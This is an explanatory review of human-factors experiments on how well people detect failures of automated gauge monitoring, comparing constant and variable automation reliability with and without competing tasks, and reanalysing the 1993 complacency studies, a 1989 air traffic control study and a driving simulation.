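# Monitoring automation for failures: constant and variable reliability, and the effect of competing tasks

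## What it means to monitor automation, and how it is tested

Monitoring automation means watching a machine do a job in order to catch its errors. For example, a person watches the displays, often while doing something else, as an autopilot holds a course or a control system keeps a power plant's temperatures within limits. The machine corrects the faults it detects, but when it misses one, the person has to notice it and correct it by hand. There is usually no alarm, because the equipment that would raise it is the same equipment that missed the fault.

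*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes a case from real operations. On 16 May 1976, radar data processing failed for five minutes at Miami Center, an air traffic control facility. The controllers' display froze, but the indication that should have alerted them also failed, and the screens still looked normal.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have mostly studied the problem using desktop computer simulations of flight-deck work. They have focused on whether the automation's reliability stays constant or changes, and whether the operator has other tasks. Research on these two conditions together goes back to 1993, when Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported their results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They found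 that people with other tasks missed most failures of an automated monitor when its reliability was constant, but caught most of them when its reliability alternated. People who only had to watch the automation caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

### Malfunctions, failures and rates

The word "failure" can refer to the monitored system or to the automation that monitors it. A *malfunction* is a fault in the monitored system, such as an engine gauge drifting out of range, which the automation should detect and correct. An *automation failure* is a malfunction that the automation does not detect, so the operator must notice and correct it. This can happen even if the automation keeps working and misses only one fault.

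Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, scheduled 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block. *Automation reliability* is the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detects in a given period. At the higher of their two settings, the automation detected 14 of the 16 (87.5%) and left two for the operator. At the lower setting, it detected nine (56.25%) and left seven. The operator's *detection rate* is the percentage of automation failures that he or she detects within the time allowed. An operator who detects one of the two failures in a high-reliability block has a detection rate of 50%, even though the operator and the automation together detected 15 of the 16 malfunctions.

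With two failures in a block, an operator's detection rate for that block can only be 0, 50 or 100%. One block from one operator is therefore a very imprecise measure, so researchers average over many blocks and many operators.

*Constant reliability* stays at the same level, high or low, from block to block. Automation that catches 14 of 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block is constant, even though it misses two each time. *Variable reliability* alternates between a low and a high level, switching every 10 minutes in the original experiment. Two blocks of variable automation contain nine failures (seven and two), the same total as one constant-low block and one constant-high block. If half of the constant group works at each level, the constant and variable groups meet the same number of failures on average, so the number of failures can't explain any difference between them.

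Experiments also vary what else the operator has to do. In a *multitask condition*, the operator performs other tasks by hand while watching the automated one. In a *single-task condition*, the operator only watches the automated task. A *manual baseline* is how well the operator detects malfunctions without automation. Experimenters want one because otherwise a low detection rate might only mean that the gauges are hard to read.

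### The word "complacency"

People in aviation blamed accidents on complacency well before anyone tried to measure it. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* includes a paper by John McDonald and William Barnhart titled "Complacency – It Kills, and Data Without Tears".

By then the United States had an official system for collecting such cases, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA started in April 1976 under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration. It takes voluntary, confidential reports from anyone who has seen or taken part in something that seemed to threaten flight safety. Analysts remove the names, then summarise and classify each report. Billings and colleagues counted 1,464 reports in the first three months; in a sample of them, 62% came from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic control staff. The researchers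 already listed automation, in the air and on the ground, among the subjects they planned to study, because it had brought human-factors problems whose dangers people might not fully understand.

Complacency became one of the behavioural categories for classifying these incidents. As Parasuraman and colleagues quote it, the ASRS Coding Manual defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance and rests on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An analyst may be able to tell from a pilot's account that the pilot stopped watching, but mostly has to guess whether the pilot felt satisfied and what the pilot assumed about the aircraft. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who wrote often about cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 seminar paper whether the term was useful for air safety, and he called for experiments.

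More definitions have appeared since. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists things that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one). It also reports critics' complaint that these definitions replace one label with another. They argue that looking for self-satisfaction in a controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency if nobody explains how the self-satisfaction arises or how it makes the controller less vigilant.

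Definitions of complacency written for research on automation are narrower, but they do not agree either. *Automation induced complacency potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, treats it as sub-optimal monitoring of the automation's performance. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who studied it in a flight simulation, define it as inability to detect an automation malfunction. These definitions can classify the same person differently, because someone can monitor carefully and still miss a malfunction, or monitor carelessly and happen to look up when one occurs.

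In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found three features common to most definitions of complacency. A person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the poor monitoring has an observable effect on performance, typically a missed or late response to a fault. Researchers have come no closer than this to an agreed definition. The second feature requires a standard for how often an operator should check the system, and researchers dispute whether missed failures prove that an operator checked less often than that.

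In these experiments, *automation complacency* means poorer or slower detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control. Experimenters can establish this from key presses, without making any claim about how the operator felt.

Two related terms describe what might explain the key presses. *Sampling* is looking at a display from time to time to learn its state. *Trust* is the operator's belief that the automation will do its job, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. One airline pilot wrote, in a letter that Billings and colleagues print in full, that a few malfunctions of a ground-proximity warning system were enough to create real doubt about the device. Operators with more trust may sample less, but a questionnaire alone cannot test this.

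Complacency also differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice when the advice is wrong. A pilot who shuts down a working engine because a display recommends it shows automation bias. The monitoring experiments instead study people's failure to notice that the automation has missed a fault.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Most of these experiments use the same software, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, present it as a standard set of tasks that resemble what aircrew do in flight but that non-pilots can perform. This is useful because few research institutions have ready access to trained pilots, as Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) point out in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task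 Battery*. Researchers have used versions of the battery for more than thirty years.

NASA's original version had four tasks: tracking, fuel management, gauge monitoring and a radio task in which the operator listened for a call sign and changed frequencies. It had no automation for the gauge task, which these experiments required. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the first part of the same Navy series, Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992) describe how they rewrote the software so that a script could automate the gauge task and make the automation fail at chosen moments. Their group's experiments left out the radio task and showed the other three in separate windows on one screen.

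In the tracking window, a green circle represents the aircraft's deviation from its course. The circle keeps drifting away from the centre, and the operator uses a joystick to hold it inside a small dashed rectangle. The joystick controls the circle's speed, not its position, so pushing it left keeps the circle moving left until the operator eases off. The computer samples the circle's distance from the centre ten times a second and calculates the root mean square error by squaring the distances, averaging them and taking the square root, which makes large errors count for more than small ones.

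The fuel window shows six tanks and eight pumps. The operator has to keep two main tanks at 2,500 gallons each while each loses 800 gallons a minute. Without refilling, a main tank would run dry in just over three minutes. The operator switches the pumps on and off with number keys. Each pump moves fuel in only one direction, and the pumps work at different rates, from 400 to 800 gallons a minute. Occasionally a pump stops working for a while, and the operator has to reroute the fuel. The score is again a root mean square, here of the deviation from 2,500 gallons.

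Four vertical gauges in the upper left of the screen show the temperature and pressure of two engines. On each, a pointer wavers around the middle, staying within one mark of it. Above the gauges are a green "OK" light, normally on, and a red warning light, normally off. In a malfunction, one pointer shifts and wavers around a point above or below the middle. What happens next depends on whether the automation detects the shift. The times in the table are from Parasuraman and colleagues.

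| | The automation detects the malfunction | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | The red warning light comes on | The green "OK" light stays on |
| Operator's keys | Do nothing during the correction | Work as normal |
| Correction | The computer corrects the fault in 4 seconds | The operator has to press the key for that gauge |
| If nobody responds | Does not arise | The fault clears 10 seconds after it began |

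The 4-second delay is there to let the operator see that the automation has found the fault and dealt with it, since an instant correction would be almost invisible. When the automation fails, the only sign is the pointer itself, under a light that still reads "OK". If the operator presses the right key, the pointer jumps back to the centre and stays still for a second and a half. If the operator is looking elsewhere for the 10 seconds of the failure, the gauge returns to normal and leaves no trace of it. Neglect is easier to see in the other two tasks, where the circle drifts away and the tank empties. An operator who gives the gauges the least attention is therefore responding, at least in part, to what the screen shows, which matters when comparing the simulation with a cockpit.

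Scoring the gauge task mostly means counting key presses. A correct press within the 10 seconds is a hit. If the operator doesn't make one in that time, the failure counts as a miss, even if the operator notices the pointer later. A press when no malfunction is present is a false alarm. False alarms matter because somebody who pressed all four keys continually would catch every failure without looking at the screen. The computer also records presses of the wrong key during a real malfunction, which Parasuraman and colleagues describe as rare. It times each correct response to a tenth of a second, but reaction times exist only for the failures the operator caught, so an operator could average two seconds and still have missed nearly every failure. The tracking and fuel scores help check whether an operator caught more failures by neglecting those tasks.

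The revised battery includes another way to check whether people supervise the automation. The experimenter can make the automation perfectly reliable but have it occasionally take 10 seconds to make a correction instead of the usual four, then ask operators afterwards how many slow corrections they noticed. Parasuraman and colleagues claim only that this gives a rough estimate. The count depends on memory as well as on watching, and the experiments on constant and variable reliability use key presses instead.

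Researchers could not repeat those experiments on some later versions of the software without modifying them. According to Vogl and colleagues, NASA's 2011 update automates only the tracking task, and the basic release of OpenMATB, a free version, can automate every task but doesn't let researchers make the automation unreliable.

### Time on watch

People also miss more rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth made it famous in the 1940s with a test in which people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Nothing in that task was automated, so such a decline is not evidence of complacency in the sense used here.

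When an operator misses a gauge failure 25 minutes into a session, the cause might be either time on watch or complacency. Experimenters can try to separate the two by dividing the session into blocks and comparing detection under automation with manual detection at the same point in the session. Time on watch should reduce detection in both conditions, whereas complacency should make it worse under automation than under manual control. Comparing the single-task and multitask conditions also helps. Operators in the single-task condition, like Mackworth's observers, have one dull display to watch and nothing else to do. If tedium were the main cause of missed failures, one would expect more of them there than in the multitask condition, where operators also have to handle the joystick and the fuel pumps.

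## The 1993 experiment with three tasks at once

An earlier laboratory test of complacency was inconclusive. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some of them with an automated aid that failed once early in the session and once late. Prinzel (2002) reports in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, whereas growing complacency should have made them slower. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh thought the session was too short and gave participants too little to do. Session length is an unlikely explanation, because their own experiment also lasted two hours and its effect appeared within about 20 minutes. Having only one task is a more likely explanation, since incident reports suggested that complacency mostly affects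 pilots responsible for many things at once. The researchers therefore gave their participants three tasks.

Parasuraman and colleagues also suspected that it mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. They borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people stop thinking critically about something they always meet in the same form, and predicted that people using automation with constant or variable reliability would start out about equally good at detecting failures and then gradually diverge. The US Navy, which paid for part of the work, was considering automation that takes over tasks from a pilot and hands them back as the workload changes, and it needed to know how well people would monitor such automation.

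### Design and instructions

Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 each completed four sessions of three 10-minute blocks, for a total of 12 blocks and two hours. They did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout, while the automation handled the four gauges. The 16 malfunctions in a block came at unpredictable intervals, one every 37.5 seconds on average. Each gauge had four malfunctions, and half of the shifts were in each direction, so operators gained nothing by favouring one gauge.

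In the constant condition, the automation's reliability was high (87.5%) for half of the people and low (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable condition, half started at the low level and half at the high level. If the people were split evenly, each condition had 12 people, with six in each half.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the low level as 52%, but this must be a mistake. With 16 malfunctions in a block, detecting eight gives 50% and detecting nine gives 56.25%, with no possible score in between. Prinzel also gives 56.25%.

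People generally detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so it matters that both groups faced the same number of failures on average. The table gives the counts for the first ten blocks.

| Condition | Failures left to the operator per block | Failures per person in blocks 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 2 | 20 |
| Constant low | 7 | 70 |
| Both constant halves, averaged | 4.5 | 45 |
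| Variable | 2 and 7 in turn (4.5 on average) | 45 |

The averages match, but block scores based on two failures vary much more by chance than those based on seven. If an operator has a one-in-three chance of catching each failure, then in a block with two failures they will catch neither about 44% of the time and both about 11% of the time. Their score can therefore jump from 0 to 100% without any change in how they are watching. Chance alone gives the block score a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 33 percentage points with two failures and 18 points with seven. Averaging the scores of six such operators reduces the 33 points to about 14, so a rise or fall of 10 points from one block to the next in the constant-high half would be weak evidence of a change in monitoring.

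The instructions changed during the experiment, which affects what the results mean. Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, with instructions to give each equal attention. After giving feedback on all three, the experimenters told participants that the gauge task would now be automated, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. The experimenters also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed.

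The instructions allowed participants to watch the gauges less. If a participant detected fewer malfunctions under automation than during practice, some of the drop may have come from following them. But the instructions can't explain a difference between the constant and variable groups, because both groups heard the same ones.

The experimenters switched the automation off in every condition for the last 20 minutes (blocks 11 and 12) to simulate a catastrophic failure. The operator then had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block. If the display behaved as it did in a single automation failure, the green "OK" light stayed on. The only clue apart from the pointers would have been the absence of the red warning light, which had been coming on about every 43 seconds in high-reliability blocks.

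### Detection over the two hours

The variable group detected 82% of automation failures on average, and the constant group 33%. At these rates, a person who faced 45 failures in the first ten blocks would detect about 37 in the variable group and about 15 in the constant group.

Parasuraman and colleagues report that the variable group had a higher detection rate than the constant group in Block 1, though not significantly, and a significantly higher rate in each of the 11 blocks that followed. The variable group's rate passed 80% after Block 4, while the constant group's stayed low. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports that the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes, at the end of Block 2.

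In block 1, the two groups had not yet received different treatment. Half of the people in each group had high-reliability automation and half had low, and nobody's automation had changed level. Any difference between the groups at that point must have come from chance or from the people themselves. The F value, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, was 2.67. For two groups of 12, that corresponds to a gap of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is too uncertain to count as a real difference but too large to show that the groups began equal. The growth of the gap after block 1 is better evidence for an effect of variable reliability than the overall averages are, because the averages include any initial advantage the variable group had.

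The error degrees of freedom in the published tests also don't match the sample size. This number, reported with each F value, reflects how much independent information the test has for estimating chance variation. With 24 people in two groups it should be 22, or 20 if the analysis treats the four subgroups separately, but the 1992 report has 40. The journal paper's two experiments had 40 participants in total, but even a test of all 40 in two groups would have 38 degrees of freedom.

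A more likely source is an error term that pools the variation between people with the variation from block to block, a common method for comparing groups at each stage of an experiment. The researchers did not report whether they used it. The same results are significant with 20 or 40 degrees of freedom, provided the F values are correct. With 20, an F value has to exceed about 8.1 to be significant at the 1% level, and the lowest of the 11 later values was 8.99. The Block 1 value is not significant with either.

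People did not monitor the constant automation significantly better or worse when it caught 87.5% of malfunctions than when it caught 56.25%, which surprised the researchers. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a progress report on the Navy's research, also says that detection was worse with constant reliability, whether high or low, than with variable reliability. According to Prinzel, it did not matter whether people in the variable group began with high or low reliability.

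It seems strange that people whose automation missed seven faults every 10 minutes did not learn to watch it, but they may not have seen most of those misses. A failure that nobody corrects disappears after 10 seconds. At a detection rate of 33%, an operator in the constant-low half would notice only 2.3 of the seven failures in a block, alongside nine automatic corrections. The automation would look about 80% reliable when it was actually 56% reliable. In the constant-high half, it would look about 95% reliable. This is only a calculation, and it assumes that people noticed every automatic correction, but it suggests that the two halves had more similar experiences than the settings imply.

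When the experimenters switched the automation off, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group. The improvement is evidence against tiredness as the main reason for the earlier misses, because these people could still find faults after 100 minutes. They may have improved because they realised that the automation had stopped working, or simply because they had a fault to find every 37.5 seconds. Both groups now faced the same task with the same number of failures, so the remaining gap must have come from their earlier experience or from differences between the people. The gap lasted through both final blocks, a total of 20 minutes without any working automation.

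### Differences between people

Individuals differed widely around the group averages. Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, looked for traits that might explain this in 24 non-pilots who performed the same three tasks with automation of constant or variable reliability. The paper also found significantly worse detection with constant reliability, but it should not count as an independent repetition because these may be the same 24 people as in the experiment above.

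One of the measures was the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed it from the answers of 139 students, as they report in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Respondents rate how far they agree with 20 statements about everyday automation, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Four are fillers, and the other 16 give a score from 16 to 80. The scale measures attitudes, which Singh and colleagues distinguished from complacent behaviour. They expected the behaviour only when the attitude coincided with another condition, such as a high workload or fatigue.

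Among people with high scores on the scale, those with higher complacency potential tended to detect fewer failures (r = −0.42). The scores therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in detection within that subgroup. The subgroup was small. If it contained half of the 24 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.80 to +0.20, so there might be no relationship. Singh calls the relationship modest, which seems fair.

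People who reported feeling more energetic did better at first under constant reliability than those who felt less energetic. Introversion and extraversion made no difference. With such differences between people, the result for a group of six could depend heavily on who was in it. Replacing one person who detected 10% of failures with another who detected 90% would raise the group's average by about 13 percentage points.

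### Other explanations

Parasuraman and colleagues claimed to be the first to show an effect of complacency on performance that was free of several other influences. Their checks make some of these influences unlikely, but with groups this small, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. A comparison between two groups of six has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. A comparison between two groups of 12 is more sensitive, but it could still miss a moderate difference.

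Response times did not differ between the conditions, so the variable group does not seem to have gained its accuracy by working more slowly. This was never a very serious concern, because operators had 10 seconds to press one of four keys. A more relevant concern is that operators could have pressed keys freely and caught failures by luck. The 1992 report gives no false-alarm counts for this experiment that would rule this out.

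The groups may also have looked at the gauges at different rates, even though their response times were similar. Suppose that operators look at random moments and spot a fault whenever they look. An operator who looks often enough to catch 82% of failures would take 3.6 seconds on average to notice them. One who catches only 33% would still average only 4.7 seconds, because failures that aren't noticed before they time out count as misses and are left out of the average. A large difference in how often operators look would therefore change the average response time by only about a second, which a small experiment could easily miss.

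**Initial ability.** Both groups had similar, high detection rates when they did the gauge task by hand. This is good evidence that the constant group could read the gauges and knew which keys to press. It is weaker evidence that the groups were equally able, since a task that nearly everyone does well can't distinguish good performers from very good ones. Practice also lasted only 10 minutes, and people who do a task well when told to attend to it may not be good at checking on it while busy with something else. The variable group's lead in Block 1 may reflect some difference in ability, but an initial difference would not by itself explain why the gap kept growing.

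**Signal rate.** The researchers pointed out that people in the constant-low half faced three and a half times as many failures as those in the constant-high half but did not detect a significantly larger share of them. Each half had only six people, so this comparison could have missed a sizeable effect, and later experiments have tested the level of reliability more directly. The matched averages are a stronger argument, because they mean that the variable group had no more practice at finding failures than the constant group.

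Matching the averages can't separate changing reliability from a changing rate of failures. Every block had 16 malfunctions, so automation that became less reliable always left more failures for the operator. Morrison based a design guideline on the finding, about varying "the rate of significant events" in a monitoring task, and contrasted this with a system in which such events are constant and infrequent. The experiment fits the guideline's point about variation equally well whether it is described in terms of events or reliability. The word "infrequent" fits less well, because people in the constant-low half met a failure about every 86 seconds and still missed most of them. An experiment could separate the two descriptions by changing the number of malfunctions along with the reliability. For example, automation that caught 14 of 16 malfunctions in one block and 2 of 4 in the next would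 change in reliability but leave two failures each time.

Tracking and fuel scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so the variable group's better detection did not come from grossly neglecting the joystick and the pumps. A smaller shift of attention is harder to rule out because the fuel score is not very sensitive. In the other experiment in the same Navy report, people managed fuel better when one of the other tasks was automated, but the improvement was not significant because the scores varied so much from person to person. The tracking score is an average over 10 minutes, and a few extra glances at the gauges might hardly change it. The variable group could therefore have detected more failures by taking a little attention from the other tasks without measurably changing these scores.

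The researchers also ruled out effects of the experimenters' behaviour because everyone received the same instructions. Identical instructions would not stop an experimenter who knew a participant's condition from giving unintended hints, but there was little opportunity for this because the computer ran the malfunctions from a script and scored the key presses.

Initial ability is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because of the results in Block 1. Still, chance differences between people are unlikely to have produced a gap that widened in the predicted direction and stayed significant for 11 blocks.

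### What the operator and the automation detect together

To find out how many malfunctions get past both the automation and the operator, let *R* be automation reliability and *d* the operator's detection rate, each written as a fraction. The automation detects *R* of the malfunctions and leaves 1 − *R*. The operator detects a fraction *d* of those. Joint detection is therefore

*R* + (1 − *R*)*d*

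The table applies this to the experiment's averages. The figures are illustrative because they use the constant group's overall 33% for both of its halves and assume that the variable group detected 82% of failures at both levels of reliability.

| Condition | Calculation | Joint detection | Malfunctions missed per block of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.33 | 92% | 1.3 |
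| Constant low | 0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.33 | 71% | 4.7 |
| Variable (average *R* of 0.71875) | 0.71875 + 0.28125 × 0.82 | 95% | 0.8 |

The second assumption matters little. If the variable group had instead detected 90% of failures in high-reliability blocks and 74% in low-reliability ones, its average would still be 82% and joint detection would be 94%.

The joint detection rate averages 81% across the two constant halves, against 95% for variable automation with the same average reliability. The experiment was designed to make this comparison, and Parasuraman and colleagues also found better joint performance with variable automation. The comparison with constant-high automation is more striking but less certain. Variable automation detected fewer malfunctions by itself (72% against 87.5%), but on these figures the operators more than made up the difference. They would have had to catch at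 least 70% of the automation's failures to match the joint detection rate with constant-high automation.

The advantage was largest after the experimenters switched the automation off. *R* is then zero and the formula reduces to *d*, so performance depends entirely on the operator. The researchers suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had previously been 99% to 100% reliable. They did not test this, and it would be hard to test with the same design. At 99% reliability and 16 malfunctions per block, an operator would see about one automation failure an hour, too few to measure a detection rate before the shutdown.

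The formula also implies a limit on the benefit of deliberately making very reliable automation less reliable. Constant automation at 99% would give joint detection of at least 99% for as long as it kept working, even if the operator never looked at the gauges. The variable automation in this experiment could match that only if operators caught more than 96% of the failures it missed. With automation that reliable, an operator's complacency would do almost all of its harm after the automation stopped working.

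## The 1993 experiment with monitoring as the only task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran a second experiment in which people only watched the automated gauges, with no joystick or fuel pumps to handle. They suspected, partly because of the 1989 air traffic control experiment, that these other tasks mattered. The results of that earlier experiment were less clear-cut than later summaries suggest.

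### The air traffic control experiment of 1989

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, studied a computer aid like those the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give its controllers. Those aids would point out most possible conflicts between aircraft, and controllers would have to catch the rest. Forty students with no air traffic control training watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, 20 with the aid and 20 without.

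Eight aircraft moved along each of two flight paths that did not cross. Text beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed. Participants looked for two kinds of event, each of which lasted up to 90 seconds. In the first, which was easy to see, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. In the second, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. To find these, participants had to compare altitudes among 56 possible pairs of aircraft.

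The aid helped only with the second kind of event, by showing a message in the corner of the screen. There were 24 matching pairs over the two hours, and the aid missed two of them, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Its reliability was about 92%, slightly above the high setting in the 1993 experiments. The unaided group saw the same aircraft, so their responses to the two conflicts the aid missed serve as a manual baseline.

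| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First missed conflict: people who detected it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| First missed conflict: average time | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Last missed conflict: people who detected it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Last missed conflict: average time | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The two groups were almost equally accurate, but people with the aid took twice as long on average to find the first conflict that it missed. This was complacency, if the term includes slower detection under automation than under manual control, and it occurred without any tracking or fuel task. Some people with the aid were very slow, which raised the average, but the difference was still significant in a test that uses only the rank order of the times, so a few extreme scores can't fully explain it.

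By the last missed conflict, the difference between the groups was only about two seconds and no longer significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite, that people would rely increasingly on the aid and the gap would grow. Prinzel describes people as reacting faster to the second failure, which is true but misleading, since the aided group's average barely changed. The gap closed mainly because the unaided group slowed down by almost 10 seconds. The unaided group's average for all the matching pairs also rose, from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second, as one would expect if long watches make this kind of search harder.

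The result for the last conflict is also imprecise, because each person had only one chance to detect it. With the aid, 15 of 20 people detected it, compared with 16 of 20 without. The 95% confidence interval for the aid's effect on detection ranges from a decrease of about 31 percentage points to an increase of about 21. The average detection times seem to leave out the people who never found the conflict, since including their scores of 90 seconds would have made the spread much wider. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of complacency late in the session, but it can't rule out a fairly large effect.

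### Why the other tasks became the main suspect

Thackray and Touchstone thought their participants might simply have been well motivated. They had told the aided group that backing up the automation was an important part of the job, and in their experience students took these simulations seriously. After the session, the two groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly. These ratings support the explanation only weakly, because people may not notice that they have started to rely on an aid.

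The absence of other tasks explains more. Even with the aid, participants had to search the text blocks for Xs themselves, so they kept looking where a missed conflict would appear. They found the Xs as quickly as the unaided group, and neither group missed any. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, the tracking and fuel tasks drew people's eyes away from the gauges.

The Xs may also help explain the slow response to the first conflict the computer missed. People can spot an X without comparing altitudes. The aided group may therefore have kept scanning the screen but left the comparisons to the computer until it missed a conflict. Thackray and Touchstone did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the aided group had less practice at finding matching pairs unaided.

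Still, the two studies differed in too many ways for a comparison to show that the other tasks were responsible. One important difference was the time limit. An operator who looked at the gauges at random moments, 25 seconds apart on average, and had 10 seconds to catch each failure would be expected to catch 33% of them, like the constant group in 1993. With 90 seconds, the same operator would catch 97%. This assumes that one look is enough, which was not true of the matching altitudes, but it shows that a long time limit can make infrequent checking look harmless.

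The instructions also differed. Thackray and Touchstone stressed the backup role, whereas the 1993 instructions gave priority to the tracking and fuel tasks. A better test would keep the same gauges and automation but remove the other tasks.

### The gauges alone

In the second 1993 experiment, monitoring was the only task. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, and Parasuraman and colleagues report 24 in the first, which leaves 16 for the second. If the researchers divided the 16 evenly, eight monitored automation with constant reliability and eight monitored automation with variable reliability.

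People in both conditions caught nearly all the automation failures when they had only the gauges to watch. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports that their detection was "very efficient" and that variations in reliability did not affect it.

This result is good evidence that the large effect in the first experiment depended on the other tasks. In that experiment, the constant group's detection rate was 49 percentage points below the variable group's. If constant reliability had lowered detection as much here, the constant group could have detected at most about half of the failures. Two groups of eight are too small to give a good chance of finding a moderate difference, but they are large enough to distinguish a detection rate of 33% from one of nearly 100%.

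The result also makes some simpler explanations for the poor detection in the first experiment unlikely. The failures were visible, and 10 seconds was long enough to respond to them. Constant automation did not by itself make people stop watching. Boredom can't easily explain the misses either, since monitoring alone was duller and produced hardly any.

It is less clear why the other tasks caused the trouble. When the researchers removed them, they also removed the reason to tell people to focus on them. In the first experiment, people may have missed failures because they could not keep up with three windows at once, or because they chose to check the gauges less often than they could have, having been told that the other two tasks came first. Both explanations predict good detection when the gauges are the only task. One way to separate them would be to keep all three tasks and tell some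 people to give the gauges priority. If those people then caught most failures, the order of priorities would matter more than the number of tasks.

Comparing the two experiments is also limited because the researchers randomly assigned people to constant or variable reliability only within each experiment, so the people in the second may have differed from those in the first. Such differences probably explain little here, because the first experiment's constant-reliability group did the gauge task well by hand during practice.

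### What near-perfect scores can hide

Constant reliability could still matter when monitoring is the only task. When nearly everyone catches nearly every failure, scores are near their ceiling, and one group can watch much more closely than another without scoring noticeably higher.

If operators again look at random moments, the chance of catching a failure before it disappears is

1 − *e*^(−10/*T*)

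where *T* is the average time between looks in seconds and *e* is about 2.718. To detect 82% of failures, as the variable group did with three tasks, an operator would have to look every 5.8 seconds on average. The 25 seconds that matches the constant group's 33% is about four times as long, so on this model constant reliability made people look about a quarter as often.

Now suppose that it had exactly the same effect on people who had only the gauges to watch.

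| | Average time between looks, variable reliability | Average time between looks, constant reliability | Detection rate, variable reliability | Detection rate, constant reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 5.8 seconds | 25 seconds | 82% | 33% |
| Gauges only (hypothetical) | 0.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds | Almost 100% | 99% |

The half-second in the bottom row is an assumed value for someone who watches almost continuously. For that person, looking a quarter as often lowers the detection rate by about one percentage point, a difference that an experiment with 16 people would have almost no chance of detecting. Constant reliability could therefore have the same proportional effect on how often people look in both experiments but seem to matter in only one.

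People don't look at random, and we can't tell from these scores whether constant reliability affected how closely they watched in the second experiment. The calculation shows only that when the task is this easy, equal accuracy is weak evidence that people watched equally closely.

Response times would be more informative than accuracy. In the example, the operator with constant automation would take about 1.6 seconds longer to notice a failure, and software that times key presses to a tenth of a second could measure that difference. If response times were equal, that would be much better evidence that constant reliability had made no difference than equal accuracy would be. Researchers could also make the pointer's shift smaller or give operators less time to respond, so that even those with no other task would miss some failures.

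The distinction may not matter much to an engineer deciding how to protect against failures on a similar display. A small drop in attention does no harm if an operator has 10 seconds to respond and one clear display to watch. It matters more when the signs of failure are brief or hard to recognise, because the operator then has less time to make up for a late look.

### When watching is difficult

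Driving simulations show that performance can fall well below the ceiling even without another task. In one 40-minute simulation, 60 licensed drivers sat in a car that steered and kept its speed automatically on a straight, foggy road. They only had to watch for cars stopped at intersections and press a button if one stuck out dangerously into their lane. The protruding cars count as automation failures here because the automation could not detect them and gave no warning.

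About one stopped car in 19 was dangerous, and a dangerous car stuck out by only 38 centimetres. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second. Some drivers passed one every two seconds and others every four. For some drivers, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road, while for others the side was random.

Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars after the first 10 minutes. They also detected fewer when cars came more often or when they couldn't predict which side a car would appear on. Only about 14% of the detection scores for individual 10-minute periods reached 100%, which left plenty of room for differences to show.

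False alarms also fell over the drive, so drivers may simply have become more reluctant to press the button. Dangerous cars were almost twice as common in the practice drive, and drivers may have needed time to adjust to the lower rate. But they also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, which a change in willingness to respond would not explain.

The drivers rated the work as mentally demanding and frustrating, although monitoring was their only task. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how hard monitoring is. Watching four gauges for 10-second failures is easy when there is nothing else to do, but watching a stream of briefly visible cars can be taxing even then.

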